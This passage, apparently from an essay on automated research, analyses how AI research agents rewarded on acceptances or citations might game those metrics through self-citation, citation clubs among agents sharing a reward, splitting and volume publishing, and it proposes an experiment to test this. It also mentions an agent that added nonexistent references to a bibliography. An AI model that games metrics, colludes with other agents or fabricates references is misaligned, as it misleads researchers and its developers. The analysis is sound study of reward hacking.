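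*The Distribution of the Asymptotic Number of Citations to Sets of Publications* (2015) considers a smaller case, an author whose three papers have 2, 2 and 5 citations. One new paper with two self-citations raises the author's h-index from 2 to 3, but reaching 4 takes five new papers and eight self-citations. Writing five papers could take a person a year or more, while The AI Scientist could do it for $50 to $75.

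Some people already work at roughly this speed. Retraction Watch's *How to juice your Google Scholar h-index, preprint by preprint* (2025) describes a postdoctoral researcher who uploaded ten short documents in two days. In five of them, the researcher was an author of all 37 papers cited.

Excluding self-citations would reduce the 100-paper system's total to zero, but its developer could regain those citations by running the system under several names. The table shows four ways to arrange the 100 papers.

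| Arrangement | Citations that count | h-index |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, self-citations counted | 4,950 | 50 |
| One agent, self-citations excluded | 0 | 0 |
| One agent writes 50 papers, then a second writes 50 that each cite all of them | 2,500 | 50 for the first agent |
| Ten agents take turns to write ten papers each, citing all earlier papers by the other nine | 4,500 | 9 for each agent |

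The two-agent arrangement produces the original h-index without self-citation or additional papers. People have done something similar with invented authors. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Gaming Google Scholar Citations Made Simple and Easy* (2012) describes an experiment in which researchers created six documents by a fictitious author in less than half a day, adding 774 citations to 129 papers. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (2026) proposes scores based on whether citations come from an author's own network, and predicts that researchers would respond by publishing under variants of their names or arranging to cite people outside that network.

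Whether agents would learn to form a citation club depends on how developers allocate the reward. If each agent is rewarded only for citations to its own papers, it gains from citing another agent only if that agent cites it back and training links the two citations. If all the agents are rewarded for their combined citations, each gains immediately by citing another. An evaluator could treat every citation between one developer's agents as a self-citation, but would need to know which papers those agents wrote. Two developers could also arrange for their systems to cite each other.

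### How an AI system's incentives differ from a researcher's

Low cost matters most. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, model a choice between research aimed at acceptance and more exploratory research. In simplified form:

advantage of acceptance-oriented work = cost saved + value of acceptance × difference in the chance of acceptance

Suppose acceptance is worth 100 units, and careful reviewers accept 30 per cent of exploratory papers and 20 per cent of formulaic ones. If an exploratory paper takes resources worth 15 units to produce and a formulaic one takes 12, the expected net gain is 15 units for the exploratory paper and 8 for the formulaic one. If automation cuts the resources needed for a formulaic paper to 1 unit, its expected net gain rises to 19, making it the better choice even though reviewers still prefer exploratory papers. In the model,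 a very large number of submissions can also push reviewers towards quick, superficial assessment, which favours formulaic work further. The model uses illustrative numbers and is not a forecast.

By the same arithmetic, automated research would not lead to gaming if automation also cut the effort of exploration from 15 units to 4. Formulaic work would again save only 3 units, so exploration would bring the higher net return. The risk of gaming is therefore greatest where AI systems need much less effort to write papers than to do good research.

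An AI system has no career or reputation unless its developers build one into the reward. Without one, it has no incentive to raise its h-index, but it also has nothing to lose if someone catches it gaming metrics. Researchers restrain themselves to varying degrees, and many Italian professors did not cite themselves more after 2012. But every copy of a trained model would share the same bias, so even a small one could spread much further than one researcher's.

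Developers can change a reward far more quickly than governments. When the writing agent in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) altered its bibliography, sometimes adding papers that did not exist, its developers told it to use only a verified file of references. Developers can also restore an earlier copy of a model that had not learned to game the reward. Chinese universities, by contrast, replaced banned bonuses with points. But restoring an earlier model would not remove the papers and citations the later one had already added to the literature.

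Self-citation is relatively more rewarding because citations from others arrive slowly. Citations to highly cited papers typically peak three to seven years after publication, depending on the field, while a system can cite itself as soon as it publishes again. Suppose a paper gets 2 citations from others in its first year and 30 more over the next five. Ten early self-citations would multiply its one-year score by six, from 2 to 12, but raise its six-year score by less than a third, from 32 to 42. A developer who scores papers sooner to train faster would therefore teach the system more about self-citation and less about what other researchers find useful.

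### What citations can still teach about quality

Citations still have some use as a reward. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) studied authors' rankings of their own papers. The papers they ranked higher later received more citations, even among papers with similar review scores and after excluding self-citations. Because each comparison is between papers by the same author, differences in fame between authors cannot explain the result.

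Field-adjusted citations seem to carry general information too. One of Tong and colleagues' predictors improved from 69.6 to 81.4 per cent on papers that appeared after its base model was released, so it could not have memorised their citations. A version trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics, by 3.4 and 6.5 percentage points. It must have learned something more general than which computer science topics are popular.

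The predictor's success with conference review scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test used only papers from the top and bottom tenths by rating, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. It shows only that the predictor can separate the highest-rated papers from the lowest-rated ones. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* found that models trained for one conference picked the higher-rated paper only about 60 per cent of the time, and that citations were easier to predict than review scores. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers receive few citations at first.

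Field-adjusted citations are probably good enough to help discard the weakest of many ideas. Using them as a target for prolonged training is riskier, because it would reward smaller and smaller differences in predicted citations, which could depend as much on fashion and wording as on quality.

### A ranking and a test

The table ranks the seven patterns from most to least likely. The last column assumes that the system can publish and that its reward is a total.

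| Pattern | Imitation | Citation predictor that sees only titles and abstracts | Real publications and citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeating one easy product | Some | Likely | Likely |
| 2. Selective submission | No | Only if the system can choose among its drafts | Likely |
| 3. Volume in weak outlets | No | No | Likely |
| 4. Self-citation | Little | No | Likely if self-citations count |
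| 5. Splitting | Some | Unlikely | Possible |
| 6. Citation clubs | No | No | Possible if agents share a reward |
| 7. Timing to deadlines | No | No | Only if the reward has a deadline |

Self-citation ranks fourth because it does little for a system rewarded for acceptance, and developers can easily exclude self-citations from the count. It would rank first if the reward were total citations, including self-citations. If a predictor supplied the reward, the system would be more likely to chase fashionable topics than to reproduce most of the patterns in the table.

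A simulated research community would be a good place to test the ranking. *Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which language model agents choose topics, submit and review papers, cite earlier work (including their own) and apply for grants. In simulations with only university researchers, doubling the number of papers that agents could submit from each project raised accepted output by 63 to 69 per cent. This is weak evidence that agents seek volume, because each simulated conference accepted a fixed share of submissions, so more submissions automatically produced more acceptances. The agents also could not split a study into several papers, because they submitted papers taken from the real literature.

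A proper test would need agents that write their own papers and learn from rewards. Researchers could reward some copies of a system based on total acceptances, others on total citations, and a control group on experts' judgement of individual papers. Every copy would have the same freedom to reuse a template, split a study into several papers, discard drafts, and choose its outlets, references and submission dates.

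The researchers would then measure how much each pattern increased relative to the control group. If citation clubs or deadline timing increased more than repetition and selective submission, the ranking would be wrong. Repeating the experiment without counting self-citations would test the arithmetic above. If it is right, self-citation should fall and agents that share a reward should cite one another more.
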